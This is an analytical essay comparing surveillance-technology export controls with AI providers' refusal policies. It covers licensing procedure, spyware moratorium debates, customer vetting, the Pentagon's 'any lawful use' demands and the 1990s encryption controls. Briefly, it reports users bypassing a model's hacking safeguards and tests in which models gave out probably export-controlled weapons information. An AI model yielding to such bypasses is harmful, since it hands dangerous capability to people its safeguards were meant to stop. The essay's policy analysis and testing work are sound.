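# Surveillance Technology Export Controls and What They Imply for AI Refusal Policy

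## Export controls, surveillance tools and AI refusals

An export control is a law that requires government permission before certain goods, software or know-how go to a foreign buyer. Governments wrote these laws mainly for weapons and for dual-use items, which have legitimate civilian uses as well as military or repressive ones. They added surveillance technology late. *Data, Interrupted* (Maurer and Diamond, 2015) recounts how, from 2011 on, in the aftermath of the Arab Spring, it emerged that European and North American companies had supplied security agencies in countries from Libya to Bahrain. The existing controls did not cover much of what these companies had sold.

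Companies that offer access to AI models ("providers") now face a similar choice. A customer may ask a model to help build a monitoring system, compile a profile of a journalist or run a network of fake accounts. The provider has to set a refusal policy, which determines which requests its models decline, for which users and with what exceptions. Licensing officials have worked on a comparable problem for more than a decade. Their record is useful, but how far it applies to AI refusals depends on how licences and refusals work.

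### One sale, from application to delivery

Suppose a British company wants to sell IMSI catchers, devices that intercept mobile phone traffic and track the people carrying the phones, to another country's interior ministry. The company first classifies the product by comparing its technical features with the control list, which describes the items that need an export licence. The EU's version lists this equipment under entry 5A001.f. An American exporter who is unsure of a product's classification can ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security for a ruling, which is due within 14 days under *Part 750* of the bureau's regulations.

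A product that is not on a control list may still need a licence under a catch-all control, which depends on the intended use rather than the item. The European Union's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) has one for cyber-surveillance items, which it defines as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. The control applies if the authority tells the exporter that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks make it aware of such an intention, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) interpret "aware" as having positive knowledge, so the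 mere possibility of misuse is not enough, although an exporter may not deliberately avoid finding out.

The IMSI catchers are on the list, so the company applies for a licence. Britain asks for a technical specification, quantities and values, the destination, the end user (who will finally operate the equipment) and the end use (what for), according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Standard individual export licences (SIELs)*. The company also attaches an end-user statement. Someone with authority to sign for the ministry completes it, the company submits it within six months, and its contents must match the application, according to the unit's *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance* (2025). Where the customer is a foreign government, officials may accept a copy of the purchase order or contract instead of this statement. Governments are the usual buyers of this equipment, so the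 written evidence of intended use can be quite thin.

The unit then assesses each application against published criteria, with advice from the defence and foreign ministries. It aims to decide 70% of cases within 20 working days and 99% within 60, though applications for sensitive destinations take longer. The American procedure has more stages. The Bureau of Industry and Security weighs the item, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application, and agencies that disagree can escalate the dispute through three interagency bodies to the President. US officials may also run a pre-license check on the recipient, and they consider it in their decision if the foreign government prevents the check. An EU country must find out whether another member state has refused an essentially identical deal and,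 if so, consult that state, but it can still approve the deal.

Once it has the licence, the company declares the shipment to customs and quotes the licence number. A British licence of this type generally lasts two years or until the company has exported the approved quantity. EU law also treats sending software abroad electronically, or making it available electronically to someone abroad, as an export.

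After delivery, the exporting state mostly monitors the seller. EU exporters keep records for at least five years, and British compliance officers visit the licence holder. Penalties in Britain range from losing the licence to ten years in prison. A US licence based on a false statement is void from the day of issue. Revoking a licence stops future shipments, but none of these measures affects the devices an interior ministry already has.

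Much of the content of national control lists comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement under which 42 states coordinate their lists for conventional arms and dual-use items. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) explains that members agree on additions by consensus, then put them into national law and make their own licensing decisions. No member can veto another's sale. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) points to two limits that recur throughout this history: the arrangement covers transfers but not development, possession or use, and its members do not include Israel or China, although Israel has written the Wassenaar lists into its own law.

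### The tools

The Council of the European Union's guidelines describe most of the relevant technology. Phone interception equipment captures the content of calls and messages, or the phones' identifiers, from radio signals. Network monitoring systems on an internet provider's core network extract and index traffic and map who communicates with whom. Some of them rely on deep packet inspection, which examines what data packets contain as well as where they are going. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that deep packet inspection has many legitimate cybersecurity uses.

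Commercial spyware is software, sold to governments, that covertly takes data from a target's phone or computer and can also switch on the microphone or camera. Forensic extraction tools bypass the lock on a device, usually one that police have already seized, and copy its contents in a form that a court can use. All four families have entries on the EU list, with intricate exclusions.

Face recognition and other biometric tracking are harder to classify. They identify people from their bodies, often in stored video, and the same software unlocks phones and checks passports. The guidelines exclude them from the definition of a cyber-surveillance item unless an examination of the particular product shows that its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. The definition excludes ordinary street cameras entirely. It might cover a camera network combined with AI analysis, so the exporter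 has to judge what the parts of the system do together.

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Typical methods include invented personas, concealed sponsorship, and groups of websites made to look unrelated. No entry in the guidelines' survey of listed surveillance items covers influence operations. It is hard to see how one could, because the EU definition depends on taking data from people, and an influence operation mostly sends messages to them. AI providers therefore have much less export practice to draw on when deciding how to handle requests for help with these operations.

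### The layers of a refusal policy

An AI provider carries out its equivalent of the licensing procedure in several places at once. For example, a user might ask Claude, Anthropic's model, for a program that matches protest organisers' anonymous accounts to their real names.

The first layer is a written rule. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which tells customers what they may do with its models, forbids identifying people from their pseudonymous activity in order to surveil or harass them. The second layer is the model's own refusal. Anthropic trains the model to recognise and decline harmful requests, and tests it before release. But the model can judge a request only from the conversation, so it may see no reason to refuse a user who asks for help in "linking duplicate customer records", even if the user's purpose is to unmask someone.

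Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes automated monitoring that works alongside the model. Classifiers, which are separate models, check for particular violations during a conversation. When a classifier detects one, the system can add instructions to steer the main model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. Other software summarizes many interactions to detect misuse at the account level. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example, because each post may look harmless on its own. Human investigators supplement the software, and account sanctions range from a warning to termination.

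Two further layers loosen the rules for some customers. One is verified access, which relaxes refusals for users who have proved their identity and purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a defender or an attacker, and that blanket restrictions had hindered defenders. OpenAI now calls its scheme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red tiers. Individual members need a physical security key, and the identity check includes government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* (2026). Approved users get "reduced refusals" on certain models but must still obey the usage policies, and OpenAI can withdraw its approval. Anthropic has comparable programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but its policy names none for surveillance work.

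The last layer is the negotiated contract. Anthropic reserves the right to negotiate different restrictions with certain government customers, tailored to their public mission and legal authorities, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The customers most likely to want surveillance tools may therefore be able to negotiate their own restrictions.

### Timeline

Most of these dates come from Korzak and from Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026).

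- **2011:** Arab Spring revelations about Western surveillance exports
- **December 2013:** Wassenaar states add network surveillance systems and items related to intrusion software to the dual-use list
- **2015:** The EU applies the new controls; the United States proposes its own version and shelves it
- **2016–2017:** Wassenaar states amend the 2013 wording
- **July 2021:** The Pegasus Project revelations
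- **September 2021:** The EU's new Dual-use Regulation enters into force; the United States adopts the amended Wassenaar controls the same year
- **2023:** The European Parliament's committee of inquiry into Pegasus reports
- **October 2024:** The Council approves guidelines on the EU catch-all control
- **February 2026:** OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber
- **September to December 2026:** The two-year window for the European Commission's evaluation of the regulation opens, and is still open at the end of the year

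### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

An export licensing authority and an AI provider both restrict access to something that many customers want for ordinary reasons, and both set access according to how much they trust the customer. EU law has general authorisations for any exporter who meets the conditions and individual ones for exports to a single named recipient, much as a provider gives everyone default access and a few customers verified access. Both also depend heavily on what the customer tells them. The Bureau of Industry and Security relies on the applicant's statements when it grants licences, and a model often has no information about a user's purpose beyond what the user has typed.

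The EU regulation controls "technical assistance", which includes instruction, advice and the transmission of working knowledge by electronic means, and so resembles what a chatbot does. The EU-wide rule on assistance covers weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, but not internal repression, which the catch-all for surveillance items addresses. An engineer who advises a foreign police force on its monitoring centre could therefore fall outside that rule, while the same advice from a model would conflict with the provider's usage policy.

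Export licensing and AI refusal differ most in what happens after a request is approved. A licence covers a transfer that is hard to undo, so officials have to predict from a file how a ministry will behave for years. A hosted model is a continuing service, so the provider can monitor its use and cut off access, which means a mistaken approval does less harm, at least in principle. However, code that the model has already written keeps working after the ban. The argument also does not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Releasing one is more like shipping the IMSI catchers.

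States and AI providers also have access to different information. A state can draw on intelligence services, question other governments, enter premises and prosecute people who lie to it. A provider has none of these powers, but its usage logs are in one respect better evidence than a licensing officer gets, because they record the use itself, while the officer sees only a promise about it. State agencies also do not always share their information well. The US Government Accountability Office found that the Bureau's data systems do not give the other reviewing agencies easy access to all the relevant information on the parties to a deal, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*.

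Export licensing and AI refusals also differ in speed and procedure. British officials have weeks to assess one sale, while Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Providers also act on less evidence. Anthropic may suspend an account on suspicion, while the EU's duty to notify begins only with positive knowledge. Exporters get more procedural protection than AI users. If the Bureau intends to refuse an application, the applicant receives written notice of the legal basis and has 20 days to respond, then 45 days to appeal once the denial is final. Someone who fails OpenAI's verification for Daybreak may get another attempt, but support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks.

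Finally, export law covers only what crosses a border. A vendor that sells to its own country's police exports nothing, and most sales between EU countries need no licence. Korzak notes that several EU governments apparently used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, without triggering any export control framework. AI refusals can apply to domestic users too. Anthropic's surveillance clauses cover anyone who uses its products, so a police department in the company's home country faces the same rule as a foreign ministry unless it has negotiated a different one. A provider can therefore restrict domestic customers, which licensing authorities never could, but it must also decide what to deny the police and intelligence services of its own democracy, which those authorities rarely had to do.

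## The case for refusing certain tools or certain customers

People who want to keep surveillance technology from abusers disagree about whether a supplier should judge the tool or the customer and their purpose. Some hold that certain products are so easy to abuse, and the abuse so hard to detect, that nobody should supply them to anyone until safeguards exist. Others focus on the customer and the purpose because the same interception system can serve a police force supervised by a court or a secret police with no oversight. An AI provider has to take a side when it decides whether any customer should be able to have a refusal lifted.

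### Supplying nobody

In the UN Human Rights Council's *Surveillance and human rights* (2019), David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged states to stop the export, sale, transfer, use and servicing of privately developed surveillance tools until they had a safeguards regime that complied with human rights.

Kaye began with the surveillance industry's secrecy, writing that nearly everything the public knows about the industry came from investigative reporters and forensic researchers such as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. An abuse never counts against the customer if no outsider happens to find it.

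Targets who do find out have few places to complain. When an Amnesty International employee received a WhatsApp message that researchers linked to Pegasus, Amnesty asked Israel's defence ministry to revoke NSO Group's export licence. The ministry's export control agency would neither confirm nor deny that the licence existed, but said NSO's licences were consistent with international obligations. In Britain, Privacy International and other groups complained that Gamma, the company behind the FinFisher spyware, had supplied Bahrain. The official body that handles such complaints made recommendations to Gamma, but Kaye found no evidence that the company had acknowledged them.

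Hacking Team, a spyware company, published a policy of reviewing buyers for human rights concerns but did not explain what it did with the results. It also advertised an outside panel of experts to review sales, but Citizen Lab concluded that the panel was apparently a single law firm, whose advice Hacking Team did not always follow.

Kaye allowed that some companies might be sincere, but he objected that outsiders could not tell, and that journalists and activists would bear the risk in the meantime. So he put the burden of proof on the supplier. Governments could resume licensing on convincing evidence either that technical limits confine a tool to lawful uses or that exports go only to countries where an independent court authorises its use. The condition about courts is a test of the customer, and to that extent Kaye's moratorium is a pause until licensing by end user works. A government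 that trusts its own judges could argue that the pause should not apply to it.

States did not take up the idea, but campaigners and UN experts did. The Human Rights Council passed a resolution on digital technology that July without mentioning Kaye's report, according to Computer Weekly's *UN resolution ignores special rapporteur's call for halt to spyware sales* (2019). After the Pegasus revelations of July 2021, the digital rights group Access Now and a coalition of other organisations called for a moratorium in an open letter, as Scoop's *Enough Is Enough! States Must Intervene On NSO Group's Unchecked Power* recounts. Eight UN experts repeated the call the next month, according to UN News' *Spyware* (2021).

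Some of these groups then concluded that a pause was not enough. By late 2022, Rand Hammoud of Access Now wanted an outright ban on invasive spyware, arguing that "there is no rights-respecting use of this technology" (quoted in Scoop's *EU Calls For Spyware Moratorium, But No Ban To Protect Human Rights*). Amnesty International's *Costa Rica* (2023) called for a temporary halt on spyware whose functions an operator can limit and whose use an outsider can audit, and a ban on all other spyware, including Pegasus.

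Amnesty International (2025) argues that a Pegasus search cannot be proportionate to the suspected crime, because the tool gives its operator access to the whole phone by default, and that nobody can independently audit its use, because its makers built it to evade detection. If that is right, independent courts are not a sufficient safeguard either, which rules out the exception Kaye left open. A judge can approve a search of one suspect's messages but has no reliable way to check what the police took.

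EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects to spyware even when the customer would never abuse it. Spyware mostly gets into phones through unfixed security flaws, and a government that wants to keep using a flaw has a reason to leave it unfixed, which exposes everyone else with the same software. EDRi's *Spyware and state abuse* (2025) therefore proposes an EU-wide ban on developing, selling, exporting and using spyware, whoever the user is.

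The point about audits is strong for covert phone spyware but much weaker for other tools that Kaye covered, such as face recognition and deep packet inspection. An agency could log every search on those systems and let an inspector read the log. Amnesty wants a ban on using face recognition to pick people out of a crowd or database, but for a different reason. It regards the technique as mass surveillance by its nature.

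For an AI provider, the equivalent of a ban is a refusal that applies to every customer, including those with verified access or a negotiated government contract. Amnesty's test of whether anyone can limit and audit the use also suggests that the case for such a refusal is stronger for requests to build tools than for requests to analyse a particular set of records. A provider can stop an analysis that runs on its own servers, although reading its own logs is hardly an independent audit, but it cannot stop a program that the customer runs elsewhere.

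### Judging the customer and the use

Licensing officials mostly judge the customer rather than the product. American reviewers weigh the reliability of each party to a sale, and the EU's catch-all control depends on what the buyer intends to do with the item. This approach has a solid legal basis because human rights law does not forbid surveillance as such. OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, accepted in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2022) that states may sometimes use intrusive surveillance to protect national security or public order, but never for political or business reasons. It added that spyware would pass the tests of necessity and proportionality in very few situations. Liz Throssel, presenting the report, described hacking a personal device as a last resort against a specific serious crime or security threat, according to UN Geneva's *Bi-Weekly Press Briefing*. Officials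 cannot tell whether a police force is meeting that standard by inspecting the product.

Privacy International turned the idea into a rule for licensing officials, and Kaye endorsed it. Officials should refuse a licence if there is a substantial risk that the buyer will use the export to violate human rights, if the destination has no law governing the tool's use, or if its law falls short of international standards. The last two tests are much easier to apply consistently, because officials only have to read the destination's statutes rather than predict what the buyer will do. The "substantial risk" in the first test is a lower threshold than the positive knowledge that triggers an EU exporter's duty to notify.

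Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, writing as UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, also preferred far-reaching regulation to a blanket ban, though she did not rule a ban out. She criticised existing export controls for leaving each exporting state so much latitude that vendors can choose the most lenient jurisdiction. Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) want European countries to target individual companies by copying the US Entity List and putting abusive spyware vendors on it. The US list names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with specified items without a licence.

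These camps overlap. OHCHR describes lawful uses of hacking tools but also supports a moratorium on them, and Amnesty cites Ní Aoláin's paper in support of the ban it calls for. Kaye told a US Senate subcommittee in 2024 that civil society experts had come to argue for a range of responses, including regulation, tighter export controls and, in some cases, a ban (*Written Testimony of David Kaye*).

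The argument applies easily to AI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies it to requests for help with hacking, where only the user's intent separates legitimate security work from crime. The conversation may not reveal that intent, so a provider that wants to distinguish between customers needs information from outside the conversation. Two proposals describe how to collect it.

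### Customer checks from banking and the spyware market

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that companies that rent out computing power vet their customers as US banks do. US banks have to identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns them, look harder at risky ones and report suspicious activity. The proposal would cover any customer above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at the amount of computation used to train models like GPT-4.

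The company would collect the customer's registration details, the names of its directors, and the identities of the people who control or own at least a quarter of it. It would check these against government registries and lists of restricted parties. It would also ask what the computing power was for, watch for usage that did not match the answer, and report high-risk customers to the government. It could cut off a customer at any point.

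Banking is only a partly encouraging model. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators failed to enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers also learned to split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

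For surveillance, the larger difficulty is that the scheme is better at establishing who customers are than what they are doing. Egan and Heim expected identity and ownership to be fairly easy to establish, since companies already give this information to their banks. They thought stated purposes would be hard to verify, because cloud companies promise privacy and some design their services so that they cannot see customers' data. The proposal also concerns the training of very large models, so an interior ministry that paid for access to a finished model and fed it phone records would fall far below the threshold.

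The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) deals with access to finished models. The think tank had mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors set up subsidiaries abroad to get around export controls at home. The Israeli vendor QuaDream, for example, reached European customers through a foreign subsidiary. The think tank sees the same weakness in AI controls. OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. This was legal because US export law does not extend AI restrictions on a parent company to its subsidiaries.

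The Atlantic Council mainly proposes making ownership visible throughout the chain of AI resellers and business customers. It would also track the officers and owners of restricted companies, because spyware founders and staff tend to reappear under new company names. Finally, it would screen investment in offensive AI abroad and bring allies into the same rules.

The analogy is useful but not exact. Spyware sellers moved between countries to escape control, whereas in AI the buyers do. More importantly, the Atlantic Council is worried about Chinese companies that copy American models or use them for cyberattacks, so its checks are designed to find hidden ties to an adversary. A friendly government's interior ministry has no hidden owners, so it could pass every check and then use the model to compile files on its critics. A provider that adopted the whole package would know much more about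 who its customers are and who owns them, but it would still need a separate rule for deciding which of them to trust with surveillance.

### One request under both approaches

Suppose a contractor for an interior ministry asks a model to write software that uses phone records and social media connections to show who is in touch with a protest movement's organisers, how often and through whom.

Campaigners' own definitions might not cover a program that maps contacts by sorting records a ministry already holds. EDRi defines spyware as software that covertly infiltrates a device, which such a program does not do. The list of AI tools to prohibit in Amnesty International's *Impact of Digital and AI-Assisted Surveillance on Assembly and Association Rights* (2026) includes predictive policing and social scoring but not contact mapping.

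Their reasons fit it well, however. People in the database would not know they were there, so they could not complain, and nobody could check a promise to include only violent suspects. Much of the harm would also fall on people who had not organised anything. *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026), by the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, describes how colleagues, donors and even relatives may keep away from activists for fear of guilt by association. Galina Timchenko, who publishes the Russian-language outlet Meduza and was a Pegasus target, feared physical attack. In a statement that Kaye quoted to the Senate subcommittee, she added that if she were in Russia, her main fear would be how to protect her partners, because the attackers now had her whole contact list. The contractor's software would produce a similar list without hacking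 a phone. A provider that follows this reasoning declines the request, whoever makes it.

A provider that judges customers asks more questions before deciding. If the ministry jails its critics, the provider still refuses. But it would probably help a police unit that is investigating an arson attack at a demonstration and has a warrant naming two suspects and covering one week of records. It would probably also help the demonstration's organisers if they wanted to see how exposed their network is. The code would be nearly identical in all three cases.

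So the disagreement is over the police unit and the organisers. Refusing the organisers is hard to defend, and anyone who favours a fixed refusal has to accept that as a drawback. Whether to refuse the police unit is harder to decide. The force will still have its contact mapper after the warrant expires and could use it again at the next election, and outsiders may never find out. Supporters of end-user control would answer that this is a reason to supervise the police, and that a refusal treats a lawful investigation like an operation by secret police. As a compromise, the provider could analyse the phone records covered by the warrant on its own servers instead of handing over the software. It could then stop the work if the purpose changed, but it would be holding the records itself and taking part in a criminal investigation.

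Several findings would weaken the case for a fixed refusal. The most damaging would be evidence that independent inspectors had audited a covert tool in use, caught abuses early and got victims compensated, because the argument assumes that this cannot happen. The case would also be weaker if no workable definition could separate the dangerous tools from ordinary software, or if refused governments got equivalent tools elsewhere within weeks.

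The case for end-user control would be weaker if licensing authorities, with intelligence reports and weeks to consider each sale, still approved buyers who went on to spy on journalists. It would be weaker still if police forces that need a judge's warrant abused these tools about as often as forces that do not. The strongest evidence against it would be that the abusers' applications had looked the same as other buyers', since more checks of the same kind would not have caught them.

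## The case for following the law or restricting little

An AI provider that adopts a fixed refusal or vets its customers will turn away some legal work. Spyware vendors and some US officials think a company should instead supply whatever the law allows and leave the rest to governments, which answer to voters. Many people in software object for a more practical reason: restrictions on software burden honest users and barely slow people determined to misuse it.

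### Leaving the decision to governments

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021) sets out the vendor's case. NSO had 60 customers in 40 countries, all of them intelligence, police or military agencies. It said that it licenses Pegasus to these agencies but does not operate it and cannot see whom they target, because states do not and should not share such sensitive information with a supplier. Export authorities in Israel, Bulgaria and Cyprus regulate its sales, and Israel's defence ministry does its own human rights analysis of potential customers. On this account, the seller's government decides which agencies may buy the software, and the choice of whom to investigate belongs to the buyer's government. An Israeli judge accepted a good part of this argument when dismissing Amnesty's petition against NSO, ruling that the ministry's licensing process has enough human rights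 safeguards, according to The Algemeiner's *Israeli Court Dismisses Amnesty’s Petition Against Spyware Firm NSO*.

American officials want AI companies to accept a similar division of labour. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told its buyers to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days. That March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), under which an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". But the draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, so refusals that came from training could still have been allowed.

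Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the democratic argument during his department's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. He told reporters that Congress writes the bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own restrictions is making policy without being elected to do so (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026)). He accepted safeguards in principle but wanted them tuned to military work.

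This argument deserves sympathy even though it came out of a contract dispute. Voters cannot remove a provider's executives, and a later owner could use the same power of refusal against investigators looking into the owner's friends. Executives also know less than the agencies they refuse. A request to profile the members of a student group looks like persecution, but the police may have an informant's report about a bomb and be unable to share it with a software company.

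Company decisions can also be hard to predict. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic wanted to decide for itself whether to allow exceptions to its terms of service. He replied that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people would need. He also worried that a model might refuse mid-operation and leave troops at risk, according to Fortune (2026). A statute at least applies to every supplier, whereas two companies with different usage policies could give the same police force opposite answers about the same warrant.

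The best reply is that the law protects people poorly where an abusive government writes it. If a country makes it a crime to insult the president, police who unmask the president's anonymous critics act lawfully, and a provider that has promised to support any lawful use has no grounds to refuse them.

Elections in the exporting country do little to protect government critics abroad. Citizen Lab linked NSO's technology to political surveillance in Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but most of the people under surveillance there presumably had no vote in Israel, whose defence ministry licensed NSO's exports. The democratic argument is therefore weaker for exports, where spyware vendors rely on it, than for an agency's use of a tool at home, where the people targeted can appeal to courts and a legislature.

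NSO does not really treat legality as sufficient either. Its 2021 report listed over $300 million in sales it had rejected on human rights grounds, and more than 55 countries it would not sell to, for reasons including human rights and corruption. It described its standards as higher than most states' export requirements. NSO would not need such a list if it believed governments should settle these questions. It also reported that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the uses of Pegasus over three years, but that figure excludes undiscovered abuse. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) found that NSO's newest report omits how many customers it rejected, suspended or terminated.

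Even a democracy's laws can lag behind the technology. According to another Fortune (2026) report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social connections, each innocuous alone, into a full portrait of any American. When analysts had to assemble each profile by hand, the time this took limited how many people they could profile, whatever the law allowed. Because the Defense Department already buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) told the department that a standard of all lawful use could permit gross violations of civil liberties.

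Michael's side can answer that Amodei and Warren should take this problem to Congress. That is right in principle, but it leaves open what a provider should do in the meantime. One answer is in GSA's second draft, from June 2026, which drops the licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and limits the government to the purposes defined in each contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Under such a contract, the agency and the provider both know in advance which uses they have agreed to.

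### What export law may already require

A company that only wants to follow the law may still have to refuse some requests. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that US export law already covers some of what AI models write. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control technical data about weapons, and the Export Administration Regulations control technology for dual-use items. Both define the controlled information by its content, such as the knowledge needed to develop or produce a listed item, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

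If a user abroad gets such information from a model, somebody has exported it. The user is the recipient, and the company that built and deployed the model controls who has access, so Just Security considers that company the most defensible candidate for the exporter. Civil liability is strict, so the company does not automatically escape it when a user tricks the model into answering.

Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public, and models learn largely from public text. But a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. The ITAR exemption also covers only information published through certain channels, such as bookshops and public libraries, and a private answer to one user is not itself a publication.

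The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert in ITAR classification, tested whether models produce controlled information. It asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the result does not show that the information works.

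Detailed instructions for making an IMSI catcher could count as controlled technology because the device is on the control list. A program that sorts phone records a ministry already holds would be much harder to fit under any entry on that list.

Compliance would be difficult even where the law is clear. Classifying a piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and whether sharing it requires a licence also depends on the recipient's nationality and location. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada but be off limits to a Russian in Russia. A model cannot reliably tell such users apart, and refusing everything close to a controlled item would make it of little use to many honest engineers. A Just Security article recommends that the government issue guidance and concentrate on the most sensitive technologies.

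On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, after reports that users could bypass their safeguards against hacking. The order treated access itself as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export so long as no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Those opinions may not protect a provider whose model writes controlled source code for someone abroad, because that code is transferred. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to the newsletter *The Government Flips The Switch*. A policy of following the law gives developers less definite guidance when the responsible agency changes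 its view of the law within a month.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

People who expect software restrictions to fail usually cite encryption first, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its strength depends partly on the key's length in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion values and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

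In the early 1990s the US government classed encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and the police feared that criminals would use strong encryption to hide theirs. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, so Netscape released two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit encryption for the United States and one with 40-bit encryption for export. The technical publisher Packt explains that Netscape had no real way to keep the stronger version inside the United States, because anyone could download the browser.

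In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypted email and files. Copies soon spread abroad, and federal investigators spent years on a criminal case against him before dropping it in 1996. The export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters legally exported the source code as a book, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages and put the program back online. A commenter in the online discussion *PGP released its source code as a book* remembers checking the scanned code at a hackers' conference in the Netherlands in 1997.

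The government also tried to influence which encryption Americans used. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, which would strongly encrypt phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and combine the halves when the police had legal authority. Use of the chip was voluntary. According to New America, two of the 320 public comments were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code whose keys the government held when many others were on sale. In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption.

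Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court in 1995, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts. Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the arms export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. Shortly before the December ruling, the government moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Patel ruled against the Commerce rules too in 1997, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999.

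The appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 Patel ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. So although the case put pressure on the government, it left no binding appeals ruling against the controls. Even a lasting victory would have limited only the government, since the First Amendment does not stop a private company from declining to write code.

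The controls worked no better abroad. In 1998 the United States persuaded the Wassenaar states to restrict encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. About a month later France announced it would drop its controls on keys of up to 128 bits, while Germany and Finland opposed any restriction (Pyetranker, 2015, *An Umbrella in a Hurricane*). Switzerland became a centre for producing encryption software. In 2000 the EU abolished controls on encryption exports between its members, and the Clinton administration then relaxed its own controls for the EU and several other countries (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*).

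The encryption controls failed even though officials could define what they covered by a single number, the key length. Definitions of surveillance tools are much less exact. Pyetranker concluded that the 2013 Wassenaar controls on intrusion software would probably fail too, because intrusion software is also dual-use and people can copy it. The encryption controls did have an effect, since foreign users who took the 40-bit browser got weak protection, while anyone who went looking for PGP could find it. This is what critics mean when they say that such rules burden the wrong people.

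### From encryption to AI models

Security researchers also object that people who defend systems often need the same code as people who attack them, because the best way to prove that a software flaw is dangerous is to write a working exploit for it, as Ruohonen and Kimppa explain. The security industry objected loudly on these grounds to a 2015 US proposal to control intrusion software. Blanket refusals by AI models also deny defenders this code, while an attacker can disguise the request or use another model.

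ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, compares the attempt to contain PGP with today's controls on AI models. It argues that nobody can control the export of mathematics once researchers publish it and competitors rebuild the results. Lawfare makes a similar case from US restrictions on advanced chips. After three years of restrictions, the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed, and several Chinese developers were at or near the frontier. Lawfare concedes that a model with strong hacking abilities could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed, but doubts that denying access would keep the United States ahead.

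The argument also applies to surveillance requests. Fraud investigators and epidemiologists map people's contacts much as an interior ministry does, and a ministry that cannot get a contact-mapping program from one model could hire a programmer to write it. How easily refused customers find a good substitute is an empirical question, but honest users certainly lose something when a model refuses.

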